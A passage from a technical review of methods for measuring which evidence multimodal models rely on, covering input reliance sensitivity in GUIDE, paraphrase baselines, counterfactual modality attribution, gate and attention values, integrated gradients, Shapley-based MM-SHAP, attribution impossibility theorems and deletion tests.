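GUIDE has no proxy labels. The target is the ordinary task answer whatever the instruction, so the gates cannot simply be switching between two sets of targets, as they might in FiLoRA. But because the right answer never changes, the loss gives the model little reason to follow the instruction or to use the "appearance" update for appearance. According to the paper, a taxonomy of cues and rough methods of locating evidence determine the groups, but the published loss has no term tying an update to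 its cues. Gate movement alone is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses posters, and the case for GUIDE depends on its tests that alter the input.

### Input RS

GUIDE's reliance sensitivity, or input RS, is the average absolute change in log-probability when researchers damage one category of evidence:

input RS = average over examples of |ln p(y | x, I) − ln p(y | x, Δ, I)|

Δ stands for the edit. If recolouring a poster halves the probability of "horror", that film contributes 0.69 nats to the input RS for appearance. It would contribute the same amount if the probability doubled.

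The team designed edits for each category in each dataset and used them only for evaluation. One of these datasets, TextVQA, consists of questions about writing in photographs.

| Dataset | Evidence | Examples of edits |
|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | Plot | Cut the summary short, delete phrases |
| MM-IMDb | Relationships | Delete sentences about how characters relate |
| MM-IMDb | Poster appearance | Change colours or textures |
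| MM-IMDb | Demographic cues | Alter or mask faces |
| TextVQA | Written text | Mask or blur the writing, corrupt characters |
| CREMA-D | Facial expression | Mask the eyes and mouth |
| CREMA-D | Voice | Shift the pitch, mask some frequencies |
| CREMA-D | Motion | Shuffle or blur frames |

Where an edit needs a location, such as the region of an action, a pretrained multimodal model proposes one.

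Input RS changed in the direction of the instructions. Predictions became more sensitive to appearance edits when the instruction emphasised appearance, and to edits of objects and relationships when it emphasised meaning. On GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, colour shifts changed far more answers under an appearance instruction than under a semantic one. Removing an object changed many answers under every instruction. This is a useful check, because a model whose answers stayed the same without the object in question could not be answering from the photograph.

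### The same answer from different evidence

The team then compared an instruction to focus on meaning with one to focus on appearance. For each dataset, the table shows how much the input RS of the average category changed, how far the average gate moved, and how often the model gave the same answer under both instructions.

| Dataset | Change in input RS | Gate change | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
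| GQA | 0.19 | 0.61 | 93.8% |
| MM-IMDb | 0.17 | 0.58 | 92.1% |
| TextVQA | 0.16 | 0.51 | 91.8% |
| CREMA-D | 0.18 | 0.55 | 91.7% |
| RAVDESS | 0.17 | 0.53 | 91.1% |

A change of 0.19 nats could mean, for example, that recolouring alters the log-probability by 0.10 nats under one instruction and by 0.29 under the other. A change of 0.29 nats alters the probability by about a third. The 0.19-nat change is direct evidence that a model's sensitivity to different cues can change while its answers stay the same, which a count of correct answers would not show.

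On GQA, replacing a neutral instruction with a semantic one changed the gates by only 0.31 and input RS by 0.09, the smallest changes among the five instruction pairs tested. Yet it changed 10.3% of the answers, more than any other pair. The same pattern appeared on all six datasets, including in the captions of Flickr30K. Instructions therefore seem to affect answers in a way that neither measure captures well, perhaps because the frozen model also receives the instruction.

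A change in input RS also has a floor above zero. The measure averages absolute differences, so random error in any category raises it and never cancels out. The ablations give some idea of how high the floor might be. These are the results for GQA, where robustness is the stability of predictions under the edits:

| Variant | Gate change | Change in input RS | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GUIDE | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
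| Static gates | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| One shared update | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt only | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

The order is the same on the other datasets. Instructions in the prompt shift input RS by 0.06, and the full method shifts it three times as much. Much of the gain comes from letting the gates respond to the model's state.

The comparison with one shared update is less clear. Each update has rank 8, so the full GQA model, with six groups, has six times as many trainable LoRA parameters as the variant with one, unless the team raised that variant's rank. Some of the benefit may come from the extra parameters and not from grouping them by meaning. FiLoRA's control, which assigned parameters to groups at random, would separate these two effects. The gate change of 0.18 for the prompt-only variant is also hard to interpret if that variant has no gates that respond to instructions.

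### Edits that affect several cues

GUIDE acknowledges that its edits are approximate and that some may affect several categories of evidence at once. In MM-IMDb, deleting a phrase from the plot and deleting a sentence about two characters can remove the same information. Masking an actor's face changes the poster's appearance as well as its demographic cues.

Suppose recolouring a poster lowers the log-probability of "horror" by 0.30 nats, but by only 0.10 nats if someone redraws the title to keep it readable. Two thirds of the apparent effect of colour then came from the title's words, but Input RS would count all 0.30 nats as an effect of appearance. Researchers can look for such overlaps by making two versions of an edit with the same intended change but different side effects.

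The overlap matters less when the same edit has different effects under two instructions, because its side effects are present both times. It matters a great deal for a claim that a model relies more on appearance than on plot, and that comparison also depends on how severe each edit is. Deleting half a summary is a harsher edit than slightly shifting a poster's colours, so it may produce a larger input RS even if the model doesn't rely more on plot.

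### Noise in core and spurious regions

An earlier version of this test used noise. For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi located core and spurious regions in images with the help of neurons that workers had labelled, then added random noise to one kind of region at a time:

edited image = x + σ·(z × m)

Here z is random noise, σ is its strength, and m is a mask with values from 0 to 1 that confines the noise to the chosen region. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise in any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise in any one core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%.

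Drakes are an extreme case. Of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature, 34 had one whose corruption reduced accuracy at least 20% more than corrupting some core feature did. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core one. Averaged over classes, the four classifiers that Singla and Feizi tested lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions. That still suggests a problem, since a model that recognised objects by their defining parts should lose much more accuracy from noise in core regions.

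The noise was mild enough that a person could still see the water. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the classifier is sensitive to noise in that region, but doesn't show that it needs the water. The water's texture may matter more than its presence, or the noise may resemble evidence for another class.

#### Inputs unlike the training data

Singla and Feizi used noise instead of black patches because the classifiers had never trained on images with blacked-out regions. If accuracy falls when a region is blacked out, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar black shape, and the drop alone does not show which.

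Covering an image with a black patch can add false evidence as well as remove real evidence. Suppose a dark film poster adds 1 to a model's margin for "horror" over "comedy", a pastel one subtracts 1, and a black rectangle counts as a very dark poster and also adds 1. Blacking out a comedy's pastel poster then raises the margin by 2, half from removing evidence for comedy and half from adding false evidence for horror. Blacking out a horror film's dark poster changes nothing, even though the model uses the poster. A mid-grey rectangle might avoid this bias, but the model has rarely seen one of those either. Choosing a replacement is similar to choosing between zero, mean and resample ablation, except that here the replacement goes into the input.

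Another option, called remove and retrain (ROAR), is to remove the evidence from the training data too and train a new model. The edited inputs then resemble the training data, but the experiment measures how well a new model can learn the task without the poster, not how much the original model depended on it. The new model might do well using the plot even if the original relied on colour.

### A harmless edit for comparison

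Almost any edit can change a model's output, even one that removes nothing important. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not evidence of gender bias on its own.

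The harmless edit has to be about as large as the edit under study. On one question about whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that replaced 5% of the text changed 6% of answers, while those that replaced 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore asked a language model for paraphrases that changed the same share of the text as the targeted edit.

They applied this baseline to an earlier finding that gender and writing style influence the treatment decisions of language models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved exaggeratedly expressive language in the smaller of two models, and none involved gender. Comparing the edits with the model's own randomness was not enough, because 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the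 effect of paraphrasing.

A strict baseline could hide real effects, so the team also ran tests with predictable results. Swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers when it was asked whether the patient was male, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no more effect on that question than paraphrasing did. The method can also detect small effects. In short biographies, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse" by about 0.5, although it changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Probability-based measures detected this shift much more easily than counts of changed answers did.

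The null results for gender are weaker evidence because they come from only 100 patient descriptions, and because a paraphrase can change the meaning of a medical text, which would make the baseline too high. They show that the earlier data do not establish a special sensitivity to gender, but they do not show that the models ignore gender.

These experiments used text only, but the same problem applies to posters, and it particularly affects input RS. Suppose recolouring raises the log-probability of the right genre by 0.1 nats for half of the films and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest. The average effect is zero, but input RS is 0.1. If cropping the poster slightly also gives 0.1, the figure reflects the model's general instability rather than its use of colour. GUIDE does not report input RS for harmless edits. A suitable edit would change the pixels about as much as recolouring does but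 keep the palette.

GUIDE's comparison of instructions partly protects against general instability, which cancels out if it is equal under both instructions. It may not be equal, because an instruction that makes the model less confident also makes its log-probabilities easier to move. But in GUIDE's results, sensitivity to appearance and sensitivity to meaning moved in opposite directions, whereas a general increase in instability would have raised both.

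### Changing a whole modality

Some tests alter all the text or the whole image, which avoids the problem of locating a cue. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, kept the evidence a task requires and changed the other modality. For image classification, they added unrelated scientific facts to the question, or a false description that linked the picture to a wrong option. For questions that needed only text, they attached an unrelated photograph or a plain black or white image. The right answer stayed the same in every case. They counted an effect only when the model's answer changed, which misses smaller shifts in probability.

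Across 15 multimodal models, misleading text caused image classification to collapse, and irrelevant images noticeably reduced accuracy on text questions. The image result is the clearer sign of spurious dependence, since a random photograph has no bearing on a text question. A false description is at least about the picture, and a system that generally benefits from relying on users' descriptions may reasonably give it some weight. Following the description is still an error here, but a different kind from being distracted by an irrelevant scientific fact.

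#### Generated replacements

Instead of blanking out a modality, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, replaced it with a plausible alternative. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, uses generative models of images and text to search for a similar image–text pair that changes the classifier's prediction. It then runs all four combinations of original and edited inputs. These invented log-odds of "horror" for two films show what the combinations reveal:

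| Poster | Plot | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 3.5 | 3 |
| original | edited | −1 | 3 |
| edited | original | 2 | 3 |
| edited | edited | −2 | −2 |

The method starts from the pair in which both inputs are edited. For film A, restoring only the poster adds 1, restoring only the plot adds 4, and restoring both adds 5.5, so the interaction is 5.5 − 1 − 4 = 0.5. For film B, restoring either input adds 5 and restoring both also adds 5, so the interaction is −5. Either of film B's inputs is sufficient by itself, so editing only one would have shown no effect. The negative interaction reveals this redundancy. Hasić and colleagues also convert the three numbers into percentages of their summed absolute values. For film B, each share is 33%, which hides the redundancy.

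The method identified the right modality for all 100 inputs to each classifier trained to use only the image or only the text. Another classifier was trained on chest X-ray studies in which a hospital's mark in the image indicated an abnormal result. The image's average share rose from 19% on ordinary studies to 78% on those where the classifier followed the mark. Erasing the mark could reverse the prediction, so a reviewer can tell from the edit, but not from a percentage alone, which evidence to examine.

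The method needs only the scores of the possible answers, so it also works through a commercial interface that provides them. For 47 dermatology cases, the text's average share of a Qwen model's decision rose from 30% for the shortest case descriptions to 53% for the longest, while the image's share fell from 42% to 16%. This pattern is plausible, but it doesn't validate the method because there was no independent measure of what the model relied on. Some commercial models do not provide probabilities, as Yang and colleagues note, and with those models, researchers can only count changed answers.

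Generated replacements reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs but do not remove it. The text and image in a mixed pair may contradict each other, for example when the plot of a comedy accompanies the poster of a horror film. The results also depend on which replacement the search finds. The search looks for edits that change the prediction, and it guides text edits more directly than image edits. Hasić and colleagues check that a changed prediction survives a slight reconstruction of the image, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a meaningful edit. The search takes 45–71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so it suits occasional audits better than continuous monitoring.

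### Dependence during generation

In a longer answer, some words may depend on the image and others may not. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Drives the Probability Game of VLMs?*, kept each answer that Qwen3-VL-8B had written and recalculated the probability of its words after removing one source of information. Letting the model write a different answer would have made the comparison meaningless.

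| Removed | Mean probability of a word | Answers that became less probable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.717 | |
| Image | 0.654 | 73% |
| Question | 0.438 | 99% |
| Earlier words of the answer | 0.032 | 100% |

The answers may have depended on the image more than its small average effect suggests, because most words in a sentence can be predicted from grammar and the words before them. If removing the image lowers the probability of one crucial word from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the other 19 unchanged, the mean over all 20 falls by only 0.04. The large effect of the earlier words is also expected, because it is hard to predict a word in the middle of a sentence without the beginning.

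Xiao and colleagues defined three "causal drives", measured in bits, to track these influences over the course of an answer. The visual drive compares the probability of the answer so far given the image with its probability given neither the image nor the question. The question drive does the same for the question, averaged over different images. The prefix drive measures the influence of the words already written. They found that the question and visual drives tended to fall during an answer while the prefix drive rose, and concluded that models come to rely more on their own earlier words.

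Much of the rise follows from the definition of the prefix drive, which divides the probability of the *current word* given the earlier ones by the probability of the *entire answer so far* without image or question. The second probability shrinks with every word, so the prefix drive can grow even when earlier words have no influence. If each word has a probability of 0.5 whatever comes before it, the prefix drive is 9 bits after ten words and 19 bits after twenty.

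The visual drive does not have this problem, but it is easy to misread. It accumulates over the answer, so it would stay level if later words did not depend on the image. A fall means that the image made the later words less probable. This can happen because the visual drive leaves out the question, and a model given only an image is unlikely to produce the answer to a question it has not seen. On a set of images designed to test whether models answer from sight or from habit, the average visual drive was −7.8 bits for answers from habit and −5.6 bits for answers based on the image. The difference is informative, but the drive is negative even for answers based on the image, so it is not an absolute measure of how much an answer depends on the image.

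Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the choice of "no image" reference mattered. With a black image as the reference, the drives followed almost the same course over time, with correlations above 0.99. This suggests that the shape of the curves is robust to that choice, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the effects, because a correlation stays the same if all the curves move up or down.

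*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also reports that access to the original image becomes progressively less important as generation proceeds. It tests this by deleting the model's stored representation of the image at different points in the answer. But by then the model has already processed the image, and its earlier words and other stored activations can carry information from it. Deleting the image partway through therefore tests whether the model still needs access to it, while testing whether the answer depends on the image requires removing it from the start.

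### When gates react to the removal

If a gate depends on the input, removing evidence can also change how the model uses the evidence that remains. In *Segregate, Refine, Integrate*, Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues (2026) built a model that judges how positive or negative a speaker's feelings are from words, voice and video. Its gates scale the audio and video information as it enters a language model. When the researchers removed video from the trained model's input, the video gates closed and the audio gates opened, mostly in the earlier gated layers, though nobody had trained the model to respond this way.

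The audio result is puzzling because the audio pathway in the published design reads only audio and text, so missing video has no obvious way to affect its gates. In GUIDE, missing video clearly can affect them, because every gate depends on the model's state, which can combine all of the inputs.

A reaction of this kind makes the measured drop harder to interpret. Suppose a model distinguishes "angry" from "sad" with the margin

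m = 2·g_video + 2·g_audio

and removing the video sets the first term to zero:

| Run | Video gate | Audio gate | Margin | Log-probability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Video removed, gates held | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.208 nats |
| Video removed, gates free | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.079 nats |

An ordinary removal test gives a change of −0.079 nats, which combines a loss of 0.208 nats from the missing video with a recovery of 0.129 nats from the louder audio. The combined figure measures how well the model manages without video, while −0.208 measures how much the video contributed to the original prediction. Someone who used −0.079 for the second purpose might conclude that the video contributed little. The same ambiguity arises when later layers compensate for an ablated component.

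Filippakopoulos and colleagues report how the gates moved, but not how much of the loss the audio recovered, so the size of this effect in a real model is unknown. To measure it, researchers would record the gates on the full input and hold them at those values after the removal. That requires access to the model's internals, which input removal otherwise doesn't need. This measurement would be a valuable addition to GUIDE, which reports how the gates change between instructions but not between intact and damaged inputs. If a blurred poster closes the appearance gate under one instruction but not under another, part of the difference in input RS comes from the gate's reaction to the blur. FiLoRA's gates can't react to damaged input because they depend only on the instruction, although the rest of the network can still compensate.

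## Gate values, attention weights and post hoc attribution

Gate values and attention weights are the easiest evidence to obtain about what a model relies on, because the model computes them anyway. Researchers can read them from a single run on the original film, without editing or switching off anything. Post hoc attribution methods require more computation to score every word and pixel. Gate values and attention weights describe how a model mixed its signals, but not whether the mixture affected the answer. Attribution scores do concern the answer, but the most popular ones cannot in general be used to predict how the answer would change after a particular change in the input.

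### Gate values as explanations

Arevalo and colleagues treat the trained gates of their two-input Gated Multimodal Unit as a measure of each input's influence. A gate near 1 passes on the signal from the poster, and a gate near 0 passes on the signal from the plot.

The first test used artificial data. For each example, a hidden switch decided which of two inputs carried information about the label and which carried noise. The network was trained only on the inputs and labels, yet its gate correlated perfectly with the switch. This is good evidence that a gate can learn to track the informative input. However, the network had only one gated unit, whose output directly determined the prediction, with no later layer that could discard it.

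The team selected gates from the genre model's many units, partly by how much information their values gave about the model's predictions, and averaged the selected values for each film. A film counted as visual if its average was above 0.5. The plot dominated for most genres, while the poster dominated for some, such as animation and family films. Arevalo and colleagues point out that this agrees with the scores of models trained on one input. The scores agree for animation, where the poster-only model had an F-score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.61 and the plot-only model 0.43. For family films, however, the plot-only model was slightly better, with 0.50 against 0.46. Such scores measure which input is more informative, but the combined model may have used the other one.

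An open gate can carry a signal that later layers ignore. Suppose a genre model has two gated units, and the last column gives the weight of each unit's output in the margin for "horror" over "comedy":

| Unit | Gate z | Poster signal | Plot signal | Output | Weight in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 4 |

The average gate is 0.55, which classifies the film as visual, although the poster's signal supplies only 0.40 of the margin of 4 × 0.82 = 3.28. Closing the first gate from 0.9 to 0 changes that unit's output from 0.67 to −0.5 but leaves the margin at 3.28. Selecting gates that vary with the predictions makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the gate and the prediction both depend on the film and can vary together even if the gate has no effect.

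A gate value also doesn't reflect the size of the signals it weights. With a poster signal of 0.05 and a plot signal of 0.9, a gate of 0.9 passes on 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 from the poster and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from the plot. Because the network computes the gate from both inputs, the plot can also affect the output by changing the gate. Suppose the poster signal is 0.8 and the plot signal is 0. A different plot whose signal is also 0 but which lowers the gate from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the output from 0.72 to 0.40, although the output consists entirely of the poster's signal.

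Later papers on gated models acknowledge that gate values are not enough to show what influences a prediction. *GUIDE* states that a change in a gate does not necessarily mean that the gate influences the prediction. Chung and colleagues found that spurious gates changed more than core gates, even though predictions were less sensitive to the spurious gates.

### Attention weights

An attention head works like a set of gates over positions in the input. It gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is the weighted sum of the signals from all positions. The weights come from a single run, with no baseline for comparison.

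As evidence, a high attention weight therefore has the same weaknesses as an open gate. An input with a low weight can also contribute more to the output than one with a high weight. For example, an image patch with a weight of 0.5 and a signal of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the output, while a word with a weight of 0.05 and a signal of 20 adds 1.0.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) give further reasons in *MM-SHAP* not to use attention to compare images with text. Attention weights cannot be negative, so they do not distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. When Parcalabescu and Frank put a wrong word into a caption, an attention-based map of CLIP gave the right and wrong words similar scores. A multimodal model can also have many heads in many layers, which direct attention within the text, within the image and between the two. There is no obvious way to combine these weights into one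 score for a feature group, so the analyst has to choose a method.

Since at least 2019, researchers have debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in text classifiers and often found little effect on the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this does not fully rule out attention as an explanation. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Serrano and Smith found that removing high-attention words often made little difference, while removing low-attention words sometimes caused severe failures.

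If a prediction stays the same when the attention weights are changed, the original attention may still have contributed, because other pathways may have compensated for the change. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this point about blocked attention. However, the experiments with changed weights show that many predictions did not need the original pattern of attention, so a high weight is poor evidence of necessity.

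*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that vision-language models often attend to the right region of an image but reason incorrectly about it. A bright spot over the poster's title may therefore show where the model collected information, but not how the model used it.

### What attribution methods compute

Attribution methods differ in how they define importance, and some of them run the model on many altered inputs:

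| Method | Score | Baseline | Runs on altered inputs | Score for the whole poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Slope of the output for each pixel | None | No | Only for a specified change |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope between the baseline and the input, times the distance | One chosen input, often a black image | Yes | Sum of the pixel scores |
| Shapley values of patches and words | Average effect of restoring one patch or word | Masked patches and words | Yes | Sum, with or without signs |
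| Shapley values of modalities | Average effect of restoring one modality | Missing modalities | Yes | Direct |

A post hoc analysis comes after training, but it can still involve interventions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both rely on interventions on the input, though not on any internal component. They differ from the removal tests in the last section mainly in that they combine the effects of many edits into one score.

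#### Gradients and integrated gradients

An input gradient is the slope of the log-probability with respect to one pixel. Adding up the gradients over a poster gives the effect of brightening every pixel slightly by the same amount, which is rarely of interest. To estimate the effect of recolouring, we can multiply each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel and add up the products. This is attribution patching applied to the input, and it can also fail when the response isn't linear. For text, the gradient is with respect to a word's vector, and a slightly different vector usually doesn't correspond to any word.

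Integrated gradients, described earlier for gates, can also score pixels. If x is the poster, b the baseline and M the output, then

score of pixel j = (x_j − b_j) × average of ∂M/∂x_j on the straight path from b to x

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the poster and its output for the baseline. The choice of baseline can therefore reverse the result. Suppose the margin for "horror" is 2 × (1 − brightness), and a poster has a brightness of 0.1:

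| Baseline | Baseline brightness | Poster's score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −0.2 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| White | 1 | +1.8 |

All three scores are correct. This poster supports "horror" slightly less than a black one would, and much more than a white one would. But a reader who sees only the first score might conclude that the dark poster counts against "horror". With a black baseline, any completely black pixel also gets a score of zero, whatever the model does with black pixels, because x_j − b_j is zero.

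#### Shapley values and MM-SHAP

A Shapley value, used earlier to divide an effect among gates, can do the same for parts of the input. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula. With p parts, the value of part j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|!·(p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of parts that leave out j, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v is the result when only those parts are present.

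MM-SHAP applies this to words and image patches. Parcalabescu and Frank hide a word by replacing it with the model's mask symbol, and hide a patch by setting its pixels to zero. Testing every combination would take 2^p runs, so they sample 2p + 1 combinations, or 81 runs for a pair with 40 parts. They then add up the absolute values for each modality and report each total as a share:

text share = Σ|φ| over words / Σ|φ| over words and patches

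They argue that this is better than measuring how far accuracy falls without the image. If a model misreads an image and answers wrongly, removing the image may leave accuracy at zero even though the model used it. The fall in accuracy is also a poor measure when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a picture, because a model that correctly rejects a mismatched pair will probably reject it without the picture too.

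On VALSE, a test of image–caption matching, the average text share for matching captions was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and 56–62% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether multimodal models rely more on text or images, and these results suggest that the answer depends on the model. The answer also depends on the measure. When LXMERT answered questions about images, its text share was 51.5%, which looks balanced, but its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 31% without the image and to 8% without the question. Parcalabescu and Frank reasonably object that the second fall reflects the task more than the model, because the task can't be done without the question.

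*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) later applied the measure to four 7-billion-parameter models that generate text. Text contributed more than the image in all four models and on every task, though the image contributed more to explanations than to answers. The same objection applies to this result, because the text includes the question and the instructions. Hiding those removes the task as well as the evidence, so a high text share doesn't establish that a model neglects the image.

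Shares also don't show how large the effects are. If hiding words changed the output by a total of 0.00062 and hiding patches changed it by 0.00038, the text share would be 62%, and it would still be 62% if both effects were a thousand times larger. The version of ALBEF fine-tuned to answer questions had a text share of 62.4%, even though it labelled every VALSE caption a mismatch, whether or not the caption fitted the picture.

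Adding absolute Shapley values can also give a modality a large share when the contributions of its parts cancel out. Suppose one half of a poster has a Shapley value of +0.3, the other half has −0.3, and the plot has +0.4. The image share is 60%, although the poster's total contribution is zero. Parcalabescu and Frank chose absolute values because they wanted to know whether a part was active, whichever way it pushed the prediction. To test whether the answer depends on the poster, it is better to treat the whole poster as a single part.

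*Lluna* (2026) computes Shapley values for sound, video and subtitles. Three modalities have only eight combinations, so the values are exact. On one task, subtitles had an average value of −0.007 nats. Their interactions with sound and with video were each about +0.029 nats, so subtitles helped more when either was present. A Shapley value includes half of each such interaction, so if there is no three-way interaction, subtitles alone would change the result by about −0.007 − 0.029 = −0.036 nats. The near-zero average would then combine a loss when subtitles appear alone with a benefit when they accompany sound and video. Missing inputs are less of a problem for the Lluna model than for most models, because it is built to work without some of its modalities.

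### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

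Integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard Shapley method for machine learning, have both properties.

The questions concern how the output changes when one feature moves within a given range of its current value. The first is whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output, and the second is whether the output responds to the feature at all. We need to answer the second to find out whether a model uses a spurious cue.

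The main theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The model must come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

An example with one feature shows why the scores fail. Suppose the feature is the darkness of a poster, with a value of 0.8 and a baseline of 0. Because this is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the margin at 0.8 minus the margin at 0.

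| | Margin at 0 | Between 0 and 0.8 | Margin at 0.8 | Score | Slope at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | Rises to 2 at 0.5, then stays level | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | Falls to −2 at 0.4, then rises | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Model A has the higher score, but making this poster slightly lighter or darker doesn't change its output. Model B has a score of zero, yet lightening the poster by 0.1 lowers its margin by 0.5. The score depends on how a model responds to inputs far from this poster, so it doesn't measure the effect of small changes to the poster.

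Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the score to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Let the test's sensitivity be the probability that it detects a sensitive model, and its specificity the probability that it clears an insensitive one, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the scores fail on the models people train. The team also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with the measured effects of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients were sometimes much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to guessing. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate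 feature. A single pixel usually has a tiny effect, so these results are weaker evidence about large regions such as a poster's title.

Shapley values still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline despite the theorem, and for some purposes that is what people need. The theorem also does not apply directly when the poster can only be present or missing, because that feature has too few values. With two modalities, the four runs used to compute the Shapley values already show the effect of removing the poster, so researchers can report it.

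#### Whether gate gradients escape

The main theorem doesn't cover Gate RS, which is not a complete method because absolute gradients do not add up to a difference in output. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that an ordinary gradient can detect sensitivity to a sufficiently small change. Their results concern input features, but the same reasoning applies if we treat a gate as a feature. A gate gradient therefore reliably describes the effect of a very small change in the gate, but not the effect of closing it, as the saturated and redundant groups showed. Gate RS also has no sign, so we cannot use it to answer the question about direction.

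Integrated gradients and Shapley values calculated over several gates are complete and linear, so the limit also applies to them if the log-probability can depend on the gates in varied enough ways. In the redundancy example, both gates received positive scores although closing either one alone had no effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, which can take many runs. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% response to a 5% change with over 90% probability. Testing only one recolouring of one poster takes two runs.

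### Checking attribution maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) gave its name to a family of simple tests. A common version replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and redraws the map. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that attribution methods can produce plausible maps that are insensitive to the model or the data. The check is still used, for example in *READ* (2026), a paper on video models. But it is easy to pass, because randomising the weights would change gate values and gate RS, and would also change a map that responded to the weights in a misleading way.

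Deletion tests are more demanding. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes one for vision-language models:

1. Rank the image patches and question words by the absolute size of their attribution scores.
2. Divide them into at most 20 groups of roughly equal size.
3. Remove the groups one after another, starting with the highest scores, and rerun the model each time. The model's written reasoning stays fixed.
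4. Measure how quickly the model's support for that reasoning falls.

An insertion test starts with all groups removed and restores them in the same order. These tests turn attribution scores into predictions about interventions, which is much better than judging a map by eye. But ranking groups by the absolute size of their scores can penalise a correct method. If a patch counts strongly against the answer, removing it early makes the answer more probable, which the test scores as a failure.

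*Saliency-R1* (2026) used deletion and insertion to compare several attribution methods, including raw attention and Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method for images), on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On one captioning dataset, its own method had a deletion score 5.5% lower (better) than the next best with 5% of the pixels removed, and 2.6% lower with 30% removed. Such a comparison ranks the methods but doesn't establish that the best one found the evidence the model used. The ranking can also depend on how a map distributes importance. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that maps which spread importance over many words are at a disadvantage, because small errors easily change how the words rank.

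#### Comparisons with token ablation

Vision-language models divide an image into patches and represent each as a vector called a token. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a study in which Neo and colleagues removed either the tokens at an object's location or the tokens that integrated gradients marked as most important. Across a wide range of token counts, removing the object's tokens impaired the models' ability to identify the object more. Agarwal concludes that gradient-based explanations are ineffective for multimodal models. The result counts against integrated gradients on this task, but one method and one task are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. Part of the gap could also arise because the object's tokens are next to each other, while removing scattered tokens may leave neighbours that contain similar information.

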